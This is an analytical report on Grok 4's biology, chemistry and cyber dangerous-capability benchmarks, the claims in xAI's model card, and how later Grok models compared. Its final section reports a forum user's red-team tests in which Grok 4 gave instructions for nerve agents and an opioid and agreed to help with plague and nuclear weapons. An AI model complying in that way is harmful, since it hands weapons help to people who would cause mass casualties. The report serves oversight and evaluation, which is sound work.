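VCT is the best dangerous capability evaluation for a worked example, because several rival models already had scores on it. eWeek reported the first set in April 2025: 43.8 per cent for OpenAI's o3, 38.6 for DeepSeek-R1, 37.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37 for o4-mini and 33.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also gave 35.4 for a model it called GPT-4. This must be o1, because TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an independent list of scores, has o1 at 35. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, and TIME noted that they answered questions in areas they had named as their own. Anthropic said Claude had gone from below expert level on VCT to comfortably above it within a year.

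For general capability, the example uses the scale of Ho and colleagues, which includes six models with VCT scores that came out before 9 July 2025. The simplest relation is a straight line, drawn so that the squared errors are as small as possible:

VCT score = 19.8 × capability − 9.8

| Model | General capability | VCT score | Score from the line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.51 | 43.8% | 39.8% | +4.0 |
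| o4-mini | 2.47 | 37% | 39.0% | −2.0 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 35.4% | 35.3% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 31% | 34.1% | −3.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 28% | 31.5% | −3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 33.6% | 29.1% | +4.5 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | Not on the same questions | 39.8% | – |

Grok 4's capability on this scale is 2.51, the same as o3's, and the line predicts a VCT score of about 40 per cent. Because the line is based on only six models, the 95 per cent prediction interval is wide, from 27 to 53 per cent. An S-shaped curve gives almost the same prediction. Simply assuming that Grok 4 would match o3 gives 44 per cent.

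Even this interval may be too narrow, because six models can lie close to a line by chance. If VCT behaved like the average benchmark in *The Price of Intelligence*, a prediction of 40 per cent would have a range of about 22 to 62. On the Artificial Analysis index quoted at launch, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tied at 70, yet their VCT scores differ by 6 points. The line predicts 35 per cent for Claude Opus 4, which has a capability of 2.26, but its close successor Opus 4.1 scored 43 on TakeoverBench's list in August.

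xAI reported 60 per cent for the API version of Grok 4, which is 20 points above the line and outside its interval. But xAI used only the text questions, and the rivals' scores appear to be for the whole test, including the questions with images. SecureBio, which helped to create VCT, reports results for the full set and the text-only part separately. Setting 60 beside o3's 43.8 as if Grok 4 had won by 16 points would be a mistake.

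It is unclear how much easier the text questions are for a model. The highest score SecureBio had recorded on the full set by April 2026 was 52.0 per cent, by a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It is hard to believe that Grok 4 would have reached 60 per cent on the same questions in the summer of 2025, some eight months earlier, so the easier questions probably explain at least part of the 8-point gap. DeepSeek-R1 provides a partial check, because it cannot process images and its 38.6 per cent presumably covers only text questions. That is well below Grok 4's score, but R1 was an older model, and xAI does not say whether it marked the answers the same way.

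So the example can't show whether Grok 4 was better at virology than its general scores implied. Restricting the test to text would have to add 20 points to the score for the line's central estimate to be right, or 7 points for the upper end of the interval to be right.

It is also a reconstruction, since Ho and colleagues published their scale in December 2025 and used Grok 4 results from after the model's release. Two of the six VCT scores, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, come from TakeoverBench, which gives the models' release dates but not the test dates. Someone working in July would have needed a cruder measure of general ability, but o3's VCT score and the evidence that Grok 4 was at about o3's level were already public.

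That person could have predicted fairly safely that Grok 4 would score higher than the virologists, and would have been right. The whole interval from 27 to 53 per cent lies above the virologists' average of 22.1 per cent, and every rival in the table had already exceeded that average.

### What breaks the prediction

If xAI had tuned Grok 4 to benchmarks, as some reviewers suspected, its place on the capability scale would be too high, and so would any score predicted from it. VCT's virology questions should be fairly hard to prepare for, because they were meant to use only material that nobody could find online. The reported score was higher than predicted, but the questions were different, so this doesn't prove the suspicion wrong.

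A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, or remove the knowledge after training. Such a model could do very well on mathematics and ordinary science but badly on WMDP, a benchmark designed partly to support this kind of removal. xAI writes that it filters its training data for quality and safety, but doesn't say whether it filters out virology. In July, an outsider had to assume that Grok 4 had learned virology like any other subject.

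Refusals can make a model's score understate its knowledge. When SecureBio gave Claude Opus 4 a test about especially dangerous human pathogens, the model refused more than 90 per cent of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Counting each refusal as a wrong answer would put one of the best models near the bottom. xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards before testing, so refusals should not have lowered its scores. The published lists do not show whether rival models refused any VCT questions. If they did, the line in the example is too low.

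Web search and other tools also change a score. xAI reported 71 per cent on VCT for the consumer version of Grok 4, 11 points more than for the API version, and did not explain why. The difference is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. It could come from tools, instructions or something else in the setup, none of which a prediction based on the underlying model alone can account for.

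General scores can correctly predict a high score on an easy test without showing how dangerous a model is. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, June 2025) found that leading models were already close to the maximum on two of the three most common biology tests, WMDP and LAB-Bench (a test of general laboratory skills), but not on the third, VCT. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, a big difference in capability produces almost no difference in score. Anyone could have correctly predicted in July that Grok 4 would do very well on WMDP, but that wouldn't have told them whether it was more dangerous than o3.

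This has since become a problem for many biology tests. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, analysed results task by task and found that many tasks no longer distinguish one model from another. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risks, so an average over all tasks would hide some of that progress.

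Some of these problems go away if one organisation tests every model the same way. SecureBio now does this on a public dashboard, which combines its results into a biology index using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. In June 2025, by contrast, Ho and Berg wrote that people rarely knew how one company's model would do on another company's tests, except on tests that were already too easy.

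## The card's biology and chemistry results

xAI had apparently never published a biology or chemistry score for any of its models before the card of 20 August. Two months earlier, Ho and Berg had found only a remark in xAI's draft risk policy that the company had looked into using four biology tests. The card has results for both the API version of Grok 4 and the consumer version, labelled Grok 4 Web.

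| Test | API version | Web version | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (text questions) | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-Bench | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
| WMDP Biology | 87% | 88% | 61% |
| WMDP Chemistry | 83% | 85% | 43% |

In August, xAI cited human scores only for VCT and BioLP-Bench. The two human scores for WMDP come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November.

Grok 4 beat the human score on every test, but its margins varied widely. The API version led by 38 points on VCT and 9 points on BioLP-Bench. xAI described both results as "superhuman performance".

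### How xAI ran the tests

xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards for these tests and used only text questions. A company can easily switch off a filter or delete a system prompt, but refusal training is part of the finished model, and xAI does not say whether it tested a copy without that training. Any remaining refusals would only have lowered the scores.

xAI disclosed little else. It did not publish the instructions it gave the model, say whether the model could use tools on these tests, or say how many times it ran each one. In BioLP-Bench an AI model marks the answers, and xAI did not name the marker.

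Other companies have published much more about how they ran their tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a developer of open models, describes running the text questions of VCT three times per model, without tools and with a fixed limit on response length. It also mentions that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers. Reflection AI removed the sign before marking because its marking program would have treated those answers as missing.

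xAI doesn't say which answer format it used for Grok 4, and this is the most important omission from its description. Each VCT question lists four to ten statements. In the format the test's designers recommend, a model must select all the correct statements and no others, with no partial credit. Ho and Berg point out that the questions also come in ordinary multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and that both are easier for models. The experts who scored 22.1 per cent used the recommended format. In November xAI called VCT a "multiple-choice benchmark", but that may just be loose wording.

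Grok 4's scores may come from an easier setup. When Reflection AI tested thirteen open models on the text questions in the hard format, the best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 per cent. Both of Grok 4's scores are higher, even though several of these models came out about a year later. Grok 4 may really have been that far ahead, since the best open models usually trail the best closed ones, but the usual delay is some months, not more than a year. The comparison is also inexact, because Reflection AI used a 2026 revision of the test with 279 questions, and the original had 322.

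### Comparing Grok 4 with the experts

The 22.1 per cent baseline and Grok 4's score cover slightly different questions. The baseline is the average score of expert virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities, both with and without images. Grok 4 answered only text questions, but in every speciality.

This mismatch matters very little. According to Reflection AI, experts averaged 21.1 per cent on the revised test's 107 text questions alone, so those questions were no easier for people than the rest. If xAI used the same answer format as the experts, Grok 4's lead on VCT is real and very large.

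The format makes the gap look more dramatic than the underlying difference in knowledge. Suppose each question has six statements and a person judges each one correctly 78 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 22 per cent. A model that judges 92 per cent of statements correctly would score 0.92⁶, or about 61 per cent. So virologists can average 22 per cent even if they are right about most of what they do in the laboratory, and a model can nearly triple their score by being moderately more reliable on each statement.

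The BioLP-Bench comparison is weaker. Its human baseline of 38.4 per cent came from graduate students, because the test's designer could not afford more senior scientists. Grok 4 beat that baseline by 9 points in the API version and 6 in the web version. xAI conceded in the Grok 4.1 card that human baselines from earlier research probably understate how well experts do on kinds of question they have experience with. It did not include this caveat in August, when it wrote that Grok 4's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines".

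The unexplained 11-point gap between the web and API versions on VCT amounts to about 12 questions, if xAI used about as many questions as the revised test's 107. Both versions presumably answered the same questions, so easier questions can't explain the web version's higher score. Some variation between runs is normal, but 12 questions would be a lot.

Web search, which the consumer apps offer, could explain the web version's higher VCT score, but it should help little on that test, since experts did poorly even with internet access. A general advantage for the web version should also have shown up on BioLP-Bench, where it scored 3 points lower than the API version. On the WMDP tests, the two were within 2 points. Whatever the cause, the version open to any member of the public scored higher on VCT, the most practical of these virology tests.

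### How xAI got from high scores to low risk

xAI named biology as its area of highest concern. It puts biological weapons ahead of other threats because they could do harm on the largest scale, and it wrote in August that leading AI models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for making them. In November it softened this to "may significantly lower".

xAI's case for releasing the model anyway has two parts. One is its distinction between capability and risk: users may be unable to get at what the model knows. The other is its safeguards. On top of safety training and instructions in the system prompt, xAI had placed filters on all its products to block detailed information or substantial help with the critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons. With these measures in place, it rated the overall risk of malicious use as low.

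xAI supported its low rating for Grok 4 with tests in which the model answered almost no harmful requests in conversation. It never argued that the model knew too little biology to be dangerous, so for biological and chemical weapons the rating depends on the safeguards as a whole. Stein-Perlman, responding to the card, thought xAI had put little effort into the biology and chemistry tests, but that their quality hardly mattered because the company was relying on its safeguards, not the results.

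xAI also didn't say which score would have worried it more, or less. Its draft policy from February had included thresholds for scores on dangerous capability evaluations. As Stein-Perlman noted, the final version in August dropped these, though it did limit how often a model may answer restricted requests or lie in a test of honesty. A VCT score of 60 per cent therefore neither passed nor failed any standard of xAI's own.

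There is much less evidence on chemistry than on biology. xAI's finding of "strong chemistry capabilities" comes from WMDP Chemistry alone, which has 408 multiple-choice questions. Ho and Berg thought that WMDP questions often resembled a science quiz more than real work. Grok 4 scored 40 points above the human figure, so it very likely knew a lot of relevant chemistry, but there was no chemical equivalent of VCT to show whether it could troubleshoot a failed synthesis. Filtering requests about chemical weapons was a sensible precaution given how little xAI had measured.

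### Radiological and nuclear weapons

xAI did not test what Grok 4 knew about radiological or nuclear weapons, and gave several reasons for thinking the risk was low. Government bodies such as the US Department of Energy restrict the relevant information, so a model is less likely to encounter it in training and less likely to be able to pass it on. Nuclear materials are hard to obtain because governments monitor and control them closely. Finally, Grok 4's system prompt covers requests about these weapons too.

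Stein-Perlman replied that Grok 4 probably lacked dangerous capabilities in this area, but that xAI's reasoning implied no model would ever have them, which he found dubious.

His objection applies most strongly to the point about secrecy. That argument works for a model that repeats what it has read, but less well for one that can work out what it hasn't read, the kind of ability xAI advertised at the launch. A test could also have checked directly whether the training data included restricted or sensitive material. The difficulty of getting materials is a better argument because it holds however capable the model is. But xAI made it specifically about nuclear weapons, and a radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, does not require bomb-grade uranium or plutonium. The system prompt is a safeguard, so it doesn't affect what the model knows.

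xAI has since added only tests of refusals. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the company reports that the model correctly refused 97.9 per cent of dangerous radiological and nuclear requests. None of the cards from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.6 includes a test of what the models know about these weapons, although xAI lists them among the risks it assesses.

### How the July inferences held up

The card's scores, well above human levels on VCT and WMDP, supported the argument from rival models that Grok 4 probably had about as much dangerous knowledge as its strongest competitors. xAI also concluded, as Anthropic and OpenAI had, that a model this good at biology needed extra protection.

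Grok 4 outscored the virologists on VCT, which had been the safest prediction in July. The API version scored 60 per cent, above the range reconstructed from rival models' scores, which ended at 53. But xAI later changed the 60 to 55 without explanation, which would put Grok 4 only 2 points above the range.

Eleventh Hour, the forum user who had tested Grok 4's refusals, was right that the abilities behind its benchmark scores extended to hazardous subjects. A written test cannot confirm the user's stronger claim, that the model would help with advanced biological weapons work at a high level of skill. The phrase "near or past a threshold" was also too vague to check, because each company set its own threshold and xAI's final policy had none for scores on biology or chemistry tests.

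Musk's launch remark that Grok 4 could outdo nearly every graduate student in every discipline is easier to check, because the BioLP-Bench baseline comes from graduate students. Grok 4 beat their average by at most 9 points, which is much less than it would take to beat nearly all of them. In November, xAI added Grok 4's results on three more biology tests, all below the human scores. It got 76 per cent on ProtocolQA, which is about experiments that have gone wrong (people got 79), 45 per cent on CloningScenarios, which has multi-step problems in genetic cloning (people got 60), and 29 per cent on FigQA, which requires reading figures from biology papers (people got 77).

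These results also qualify xAI's description of Grok 4's biology as "expert-level". All the biology tests in the August card used text only, and Grok 4 beat the human baseline on every one. The card therefore gave no indication of how badly the model read scientific figures, which matters because laboratory work involves a lot of images. It isn't clear whether xAI already had the FigQA result in August.

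The card gives mixed evidence on whether Grok 4 was better at exams than at real tasks, as some reviewers suspected. The model did best on WMDP, the most quiz-like test, and was only slightly ahead of people on BioLP-Bench, which supports the suspicion. But BioLP-Bench may be hard for every model, and the VCT result is evidence against the suspicion because that test's questions are about practical problems.

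In the card, xAI answered part of what Samuel Marks of Anthropic had asked in July. It named the evaluations and showed that it thought the results called for additional safeguards. Outsiders still had almost no evidence about whether xAI had run the tests properly.

Readers could not have learned most of this from general benchmarks, which included no practical virology and nothing on chemical weapons. Nor could they have inferred from those benchmarks that the consumer version might do better than the API version on one of the most relevant tests, or what xAI itself believed. The card's claim that Grok 4's dual-use capabilities were "a large step up from prior generation models" remains hard to verify because xAI published no scores for Grok 3 or any earlier model.

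### The same tests on later Grok models

xAI kept several of these tests in later cards, which makes it possible to see whether Grok 4's results were unusual. In September 2025 it released a cheaper model and wrote, in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), that its dual-use capabilities remained below Grok 4's. The main models followed over the next year.

| Test | Grok 4 (API) | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Human score |
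|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of card | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Aug 2026 | – |
| VCT | 60%, later 55% | 61% | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% | 22% |
| BioLP-Bench | 47% | 37% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 38% |
| WMDP Biology | 87% | 87% | 91% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 61% |
| WMDP Chemistry | 83% | 84% | 90% | 87.3% | 85.3% | 43% |
| FigQA | 29% | 34% | 66% | Not reported | Not reported | 77% |
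| CloningScenarios | 45% | 46% | 67% | Not reported | Not reported | 60% |

The scores in the VCT row, which appear to dip and then rise, may not be comparable from one card to the next. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists Grok 4 at 55 per cent, though the company had twice reported 60. The card also omits the earlier statement that xAI used only text questions.

A fresh run or a change in marking seems a more plausible explanation than a switch to the full test, which includes images. A switch is unlikely because Grok 4 was poor at reading figures and 55 per cent would have beaten the best score SecureBio had recorded on the full test by then.

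Comparisons within a single card are more reliable, because xAI presumably tested both models the same way. In the November card, Grok 4 scored 60 per cent and Grok 4.1 scored 61. In the April card, Grok 4 scored 55 and Grok 4.20 scored 54. xAI's models therefore made essentially no progress on written virology questions in the nine months after Grok 4's release.

Grok 4.5 and 4.6 scored higher, but neither model's card repeats Grok 4's result. In both cards, xAI describes VCT as a test with images but doesn't say whether xAI used the image questions, so part of the apparent rise could come from a different setup.

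WMDP adds little information, because all five models score close to the top of its range. Chemistry scores fell by almost 5 points between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6, but that is not enough evidence to conclude that the newer model knows less chemistry.

Grok 4.1's BioLP-Bench score casts doubt on the "superhuman" label. It was 10 points lower than Grok 4's and just below the human figure, although Grok 4.1 did about as well as Grok 4 or better on every other biology and chemistry test the two shared. The newer model may have been worse at finding mistakes in protocols, though xAI gave no reason why it would be. Or xAI's way of running the test may be unreliable, in which case Grok 4's 9-point lead over graduate students was weak evidence of superhuman ability. xAI left BioLP-Bench out of the next card.

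Grok 4.20 improved most clearly where Grok 4 had been weak. Its FigQA score more than doubled, which xAI attributes to training on images, and its CloningScenarios score rose above the human score. However, xAI still writes in the card that Grok 4.20 does worse than people on CloningScenarios, in a sentence almost identical to one in the Grok 4.1 card. xAI seems to have carried over the old interpretation without checking it against the new numbers.

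Together, the cards suggest that Grok 4 had already reached the level of hazardous written knowledge that xAI's models stayed at until at least April 2026, but lacked other skills a working biologist needs. The highest VCT score in any of these cards is the 71 per cent that xAI reported for the web version of Grok 4.

xAI's interpretation of such scores has become much calmer. In August 2025 it called Grok 4's biology its area of highest concern. In July 2026, xAI described Grok 4.5's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" and said that it indicated limited practical help for someone who already has training. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company wrote that Grok 4.6 was below the safety thresholds of its newer risk policy, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and that its gain in dual-use biology over Grok 4.5 was limited.

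Three weeks later, xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reported a "material improvement" in Grok 4.6's biological work over earlier models. This is compatible with the earlier statement because it is about biology in general. The claim accompanied an independent analysis by LatchBio, which had tested Grok 4.6 on tasks such as tracking pathogens through messy genetic data. The model completed 53.5 per cent of the tasks, fewer than Anthropic's Opus 5 and more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Grok 4 card had contained no outside test of biology.

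The "sub-threshold" label is harder to reconcile with the August 2025 card. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 both scored higher on VCT and WMDP than the API version of Grok 4, so if they are below xAI's threshold, Grok 4 probably was too, at least on these tests. Yet xAI treated Grok 4's results as grounds for special filters. Neither newer card gives the threshold as a number, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI set it above all of these scores or now judges the danger by something else.

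## The card's cyber results and the unnamed outside tester

xAI argued about hacking in almost the opposite way from biology. It conceded that Grok 4 knew a great deal of dangerous biology and relied on filters to keep users from getting at it. For hacking it added no special filter. It thought the model's training and instructions to refuse were enough, because current models were still much worse than professionals at carrying out whole attacks. How good Grok 4 really was at hacking therefore matters more to xAI's case than how much virology it knew.

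### The two scores

xAI reported that the API version of Grok 4 answered 79 per cent of the WMDP cyber questions correctly and solved 43 per cent of the CyBench challenges without guidance. It gave no cyber scores for the consumer version, which had done better than the API version on VCT.

The WMDP questions cover topics such as Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made attacks. GPT-4 had scored 55.3 per cent on them, so Grok 4 had considerably more knowledge of these topics than a leading model from 2023. xAI still reported no human score for comparison in its April 2026 card.

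A score of 43 per cent on CyBench's 40 challenges means about 17 were solved. The standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 40), or about 8 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 28 to 58 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because this calculation treats the challenges as independent draws from a large pool of similar ones. They come from six categories, including cryptography, web security and forensics, and a model that is weak in one category will tend to fail several of its challenges together.

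xAI ran CyBench with Inspect, an open-source testing framework. It did not say how many attempts the model had at each challenge, or how long it could work on one. Both can change the score a lot. The best CyBench result from 2024 that xAI cites in its draft risk policy is 35 per cent, but that model had ten attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. A challenge that a model solves one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of counting as solved under this rule. If Grok 4 had a single attempt, it was much further ahead of the 2024 model than the 8-point gap suggests.

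xAI also put no rival's score beside Grok 4's, so the card does not show whether 43 per cent was a good result for the summer of 2025.

### The thresholds in the February draft

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, correctly pointed out that Grok 4's cyber scores were well above the example thresholds in xAI's draft Risk Management Framework. Its biology scores were too. xAI's draft (2025) listed six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill with an example threshold for each, and Grok 4 exceeded all six thresholds.

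| Test | Example threshold | Reference score in the draft | Grok 4 (API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | 30% | 35% (best model of 2024, ten attempts) | 43% |
| WMDP Cyber | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 79% |
| WMDP Biology | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 87% |
| VCT | 15% | 22.1% (experts), 35.4% (best models, January 2025) | 60%, later 55% |
| BioLP-Bench | 20% | 38.4% (experts) | 47% |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% (experts) | 76% |

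This did not breach xAI's own policy. The draft covered only future models "not currently in development". xAI wrote that it would choose the real thresholds later, but the final version sets none for these tests.

Exceeding the example thresholds doesn't show that Grok 4 was unusually dangerous either. The draft gives existing models' scores for four of the tests, and all of those scores were already above the example thresholds. GPT-4 had passed one of these thresholds in 2023, so passing it was weak evidence of unusual danger in a 2025 model.

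The draft's example thresholds make more sense if xAI meant them for a model with its safeguards on. xAI wrote in the draft that safeguards are adequate only if the model's scores stay within the thresholds, which suggests that it expected a protected model to refuse many of the questions. Stein-Perlman also noticed that the draft was ambiguous on this point. xAI removed the safeguards before testing Grok 4, so if this reading is right, nobody outside the company knows whether the protected model would have stayed within the thresholds.

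xAI did not say what level of performance on either cyber test would indicate danger. Its evidence that Grok 4 fell short of a professional came from somebody else's tests.

### From single challenges to a whole attack

A CyBench challenge comes with the assurance that there is a solution to find, which a real intruder doesn't have. Someone attacking a company has to work out which machines it has, get into one of them, gain further access from there and reach something valuable, usually while avoiding notice.

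Testers imitate this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's test results for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes ranges with weaknesses found in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. One simulated attack on a corporate network would take a human expert more than ten hours. In 2026, Mythos Preview became the first frontier model to complete it, but it failed on a range that imitated industrial control systems.

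The two kinds of test can give very different results. By a rough calculation, a model that solves 43 per cent of CyBench challenges would complete an attack about 3 per cent of the time if the attack took four steps in a row, each as hard as an average challenge. Real attacks may be easier, because a network often has more than one way in and trying a reused password takes little skill. They may also be harder, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. A CyBench score can't be converted into a chance of completing an attack, so xAI had good reason to look for a separate test.

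xAI describes the result of that test in one sentence of the overview that opens the card's evaluations section: Grok 4's end-to-end offensive abilities "remain below the level of a human professional". Later in the card, it justifies its choice of safeguards by saying that current models are "significantly weaker" than professionals at this. That is a stronger statement, and it is about AI models in general. xAI gives no score, number of trials or description of the professionals for either one.

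The comparison also covers only a model working alone. Someone who can already do most of an attack might use Grok 4 for the one step that is too difficult or slow, and a model far below professional level at whole attacks could still help with that step.

### The removal of the tester's name

xAI does not name the outside tester in the current card. According to Stein-Perlman, it did so in the first version, where it attributed the tests to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models. He reports that xAI removed the name on 21 or 22 August, within two days of publication, together with a paragraph about the institute's work. xAI did not announce the change, and the card still has the date 20 August.

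Stein-Perlman quotes the lost paragraph in full. In it, xAI wrote that AISI had tested Grok 4 for help with chemical and biological weapons and for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the results largely confirmed xAI's own. AISI had found Grok 4 about as capable at hacking as other leading models, but less capable than professionals in a realistic environment where it had to chain several exploits together with little guidance. AISI had also found a plausible risk that Grok 4 without safeguards would help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models might.

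The paragraph was much more informative than the sentence that remains. It identified the tester, roughly described the task, and compared Grok 4 with its rivals, a comparison xAI does not make anywhere in the current card. It was also the card's only outside assessment of Grok 4 in biology, and it supported the argument from rival models that observers had been making since July. Still, xAI was describing AISI's findings, and the institute might have described them differently.

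The evidence for the edit is Stein-Perlman's account, which the current card fits well. xAI mentions third-party testing once, in the overview of its evaluations, but never describes it, as one would expect if a description had been cut. xAI now names AISI only as the developer of Inspect. When Stein-Perlman republished his essay a week after it first appeared, xAI had not replied and he had heard no disagreement from anyone. He called it somewhat suspicious that xAI had kept the claim but removed the evaluator's name, but wrote that he did not know what had happened.

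The British government has neither confirmed nor denied that AISI tested Grok. In January 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether the institute had received early access to the newest models from xAI and three other developers. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that, for commercial and security reasons, the government does not give a running commentary on which models it is testing or has access to. In the same answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he added that AISI aims to publish results where it can. He gave much the same reply in February, in *Grok* (2026), when asked whether the institute had assessed Grok for harms before its launch. A March answer, also titled *Grok* (2026), gave no more detail on what his department knew of such an assessment. None of the questions mentioned the August card.

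AISI could well have done the testing. It says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has evaluated leading models since November 2023. But AISI has not published a test of Grok 4, so outsiders cannot check xAI's claim against its results.

### METR's measurement of longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Grok 4 independently of the card. It published the result on 20 July, eleven days after the launch and a month before xAI published the card. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) lists Grok 4 among the models METR evaluated.

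METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, estimates how long each one takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do them, and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon refers to the time a human would take, not the model. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

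*tdko's Shortform*, a forum post comparing METR's results, gives Grok 4's time horizon as 1 hour 50 minutes. OpenAI's o3 had reached 1 hour 32 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August. For about two and a half weeks, Grok 4 had the longest horizon of any model METR had reported on.

This is evidence that Grok 4 was good at more than exams, since METR's tasks require a model to take many actions with tools. But at a higher standard of reliability, the longest tasks that any model before GPT-5 was expected to complete 80 per cent of the time took people 20 minutes, and tdko credits that record to o3 and Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 was therefore no better than its rivals at this standard and may have been worse, which fits users' complaints that it made simple mistakes.

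The same two figures allow a rough estimate of how Grok 4 would do on much longer tasks. If it succeeded 80 per cent of the time on 20-minute tasks and 50 per cent of the time on 110-minute tasks, its odds of success fell from 4:1 to 1:1 as tasks became five and a half times longer. If the odds kept falling at that rate, making tasks five and a half times longer again, or about ten hours, would bring them to 1:4, a 20 per cent chance. The corporate network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete is about that long.

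That figure is probably too high for a real attack. METR uses self-contained tasks with clear goals, and has found that models do worse on messier work. Only some of the tasks involve security, and nobody is trying to stop the model. METR also thinks its human times are too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than a professional doing similar work in an ordinary job. This makes xAI's claim that Grok 4 remained below a human professional quite believable, even though the tester is unnamed. But METR did not test that claim, and its result is little evidence of how much Grok 4 could help a human hacker.

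### What the launch scores could have shown

Grok 4's launch benchmarks could support a guess about its knowledge of hacking. In a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, WMDP cyber scores closely followed general ability. GPT-4's published score was 55 per cent, so it was reasonable to expect Grok 4 to do much better.

Grok 4's CyBench score was harder to predict, because multi-step work depends on reliability, which exams hardly measure. One could have started from the best model's 35 per cent in 2024 and the 55 per cent that Pimpale and colleagues forecast for January 2026. July 2025 is about halfway between the two, which suggests a score of around 45 per cent for a leading model. Grok 4 scored 43 per cent, but the match is partly luck, since the two starting figures come from different setups. The estimate also makes almost no use of the launch benchmarks, which only help to establish that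 Grok 4 was among the leading models. xAI's lead of less than 4 points on LiveCodeBench would not have improved it.

The launch scores gave no basis for judging whether Grok 4 could carry out a whole attack. From 20 July, METR's result was a better guide than any of them. It suggested that Grok 4 was slightly ahead of o3 but far from dependable on work that takes an expert most of a day. If xAI's original paragraph is accurate, AISI also found Grok 4 similar to its rivals at hacking, so an estimate based on rival models would have been roughly right here too. In July, however, no leading developer had declared its model dangerous in this area, so similarity to rivals gave little cause for alarm.

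### Cyber tests in later cards

xAI repeated both tests in April 2026 for Grok 4.20 and then largely replaced them.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Cyber | 79% | 91% | 83.2% | 90.1% |
| CyBench | 43% | 53% | Not reported | Not reported |
| CyberGym | Not reported | Not reported | 80.4%, later 79.0% | 79.7% |
| CVE-Bench | Not reported | Not reported | 35.2% | 39.8% |

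Grok 4.20's CyBench score corresponds to about four more solved challenges than Grok 4's. Even if it solved everything Grok 4 had solved plus four more, two equally good models would show such a one-sided difference by chance one time in eight. xAI no longer compared the model with human professionals. It argued that Grok 4.20 did not exceed the current frontier on CyBench and so did not substantially increase the risk, a standard that loosens whenever a competitor improves.

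CyberGym, which xAI introduced with Grok 4.5, requires a model to reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known vulnerabilities. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications. Both are closer to real hacking than a quiz is, but neither tests a whole attack. These cards include no Grok 4 score on either benchmark.

Some of the comparisons also changed from one card to the next. In July 2026, xAI listed GPT-5.5 at 73.7 per cent on CyberGym, well below Grok 4.5. In the next card, xAI listed it at 81.8 per cent, above both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. Grok 4.6 scored slightly higher than Grok 4.5 only because xAI had lowered Grok 4.5's score by 1.4 points.

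xAI now says that these abilities are most useful to defenders, who need to find and fix flaws rather than carry out complete attacks. OpenAI drew a similar distinction for GPT-5.6, but warned that the defenders' opportunity may narrow as offensive abilities improve.

The newer cards also include HackerBench, an internal xAI test that mixes harmful requests with legitimate security work. It mainly measures whether the safeguards refuse the right requests. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 per cent of the harmful or dual-use requests. Infobae's *SpaceX AI de Elon Musk lanza Grok 4.7 con mejoras en programación* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, blocked 96.7 per cent of harmful requests on a newer version of the test.

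In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI wrote that it had given third-party evaluators an unrestricted version of the model and that they had corroborated its cyber results. xAI thanks fourteen evaluation partners by name at the end of the card, but does not say which of them, if any, did this work.

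## Safeguards: outside tests in July, xAI's claims in August, and tests afterwards

xAI's low risk rating for biological and chemical weapons depended on Grok 4's safeguards. Outsiders began testing those safeguards the day after launch, almost six weeks before xAI described them.

### Eleventh Hour's tests in July

On 10 and 11 July, the forum user Eleventh Hour sent Grok 4 requests it should have refused. The model gave instructions for making two nerve agents and a synthetic opioid. It also agreed to help with nuclear weapons and growing plague bacteria, wrote extremist propaganda calling for mass killing, and described a method of suicide.

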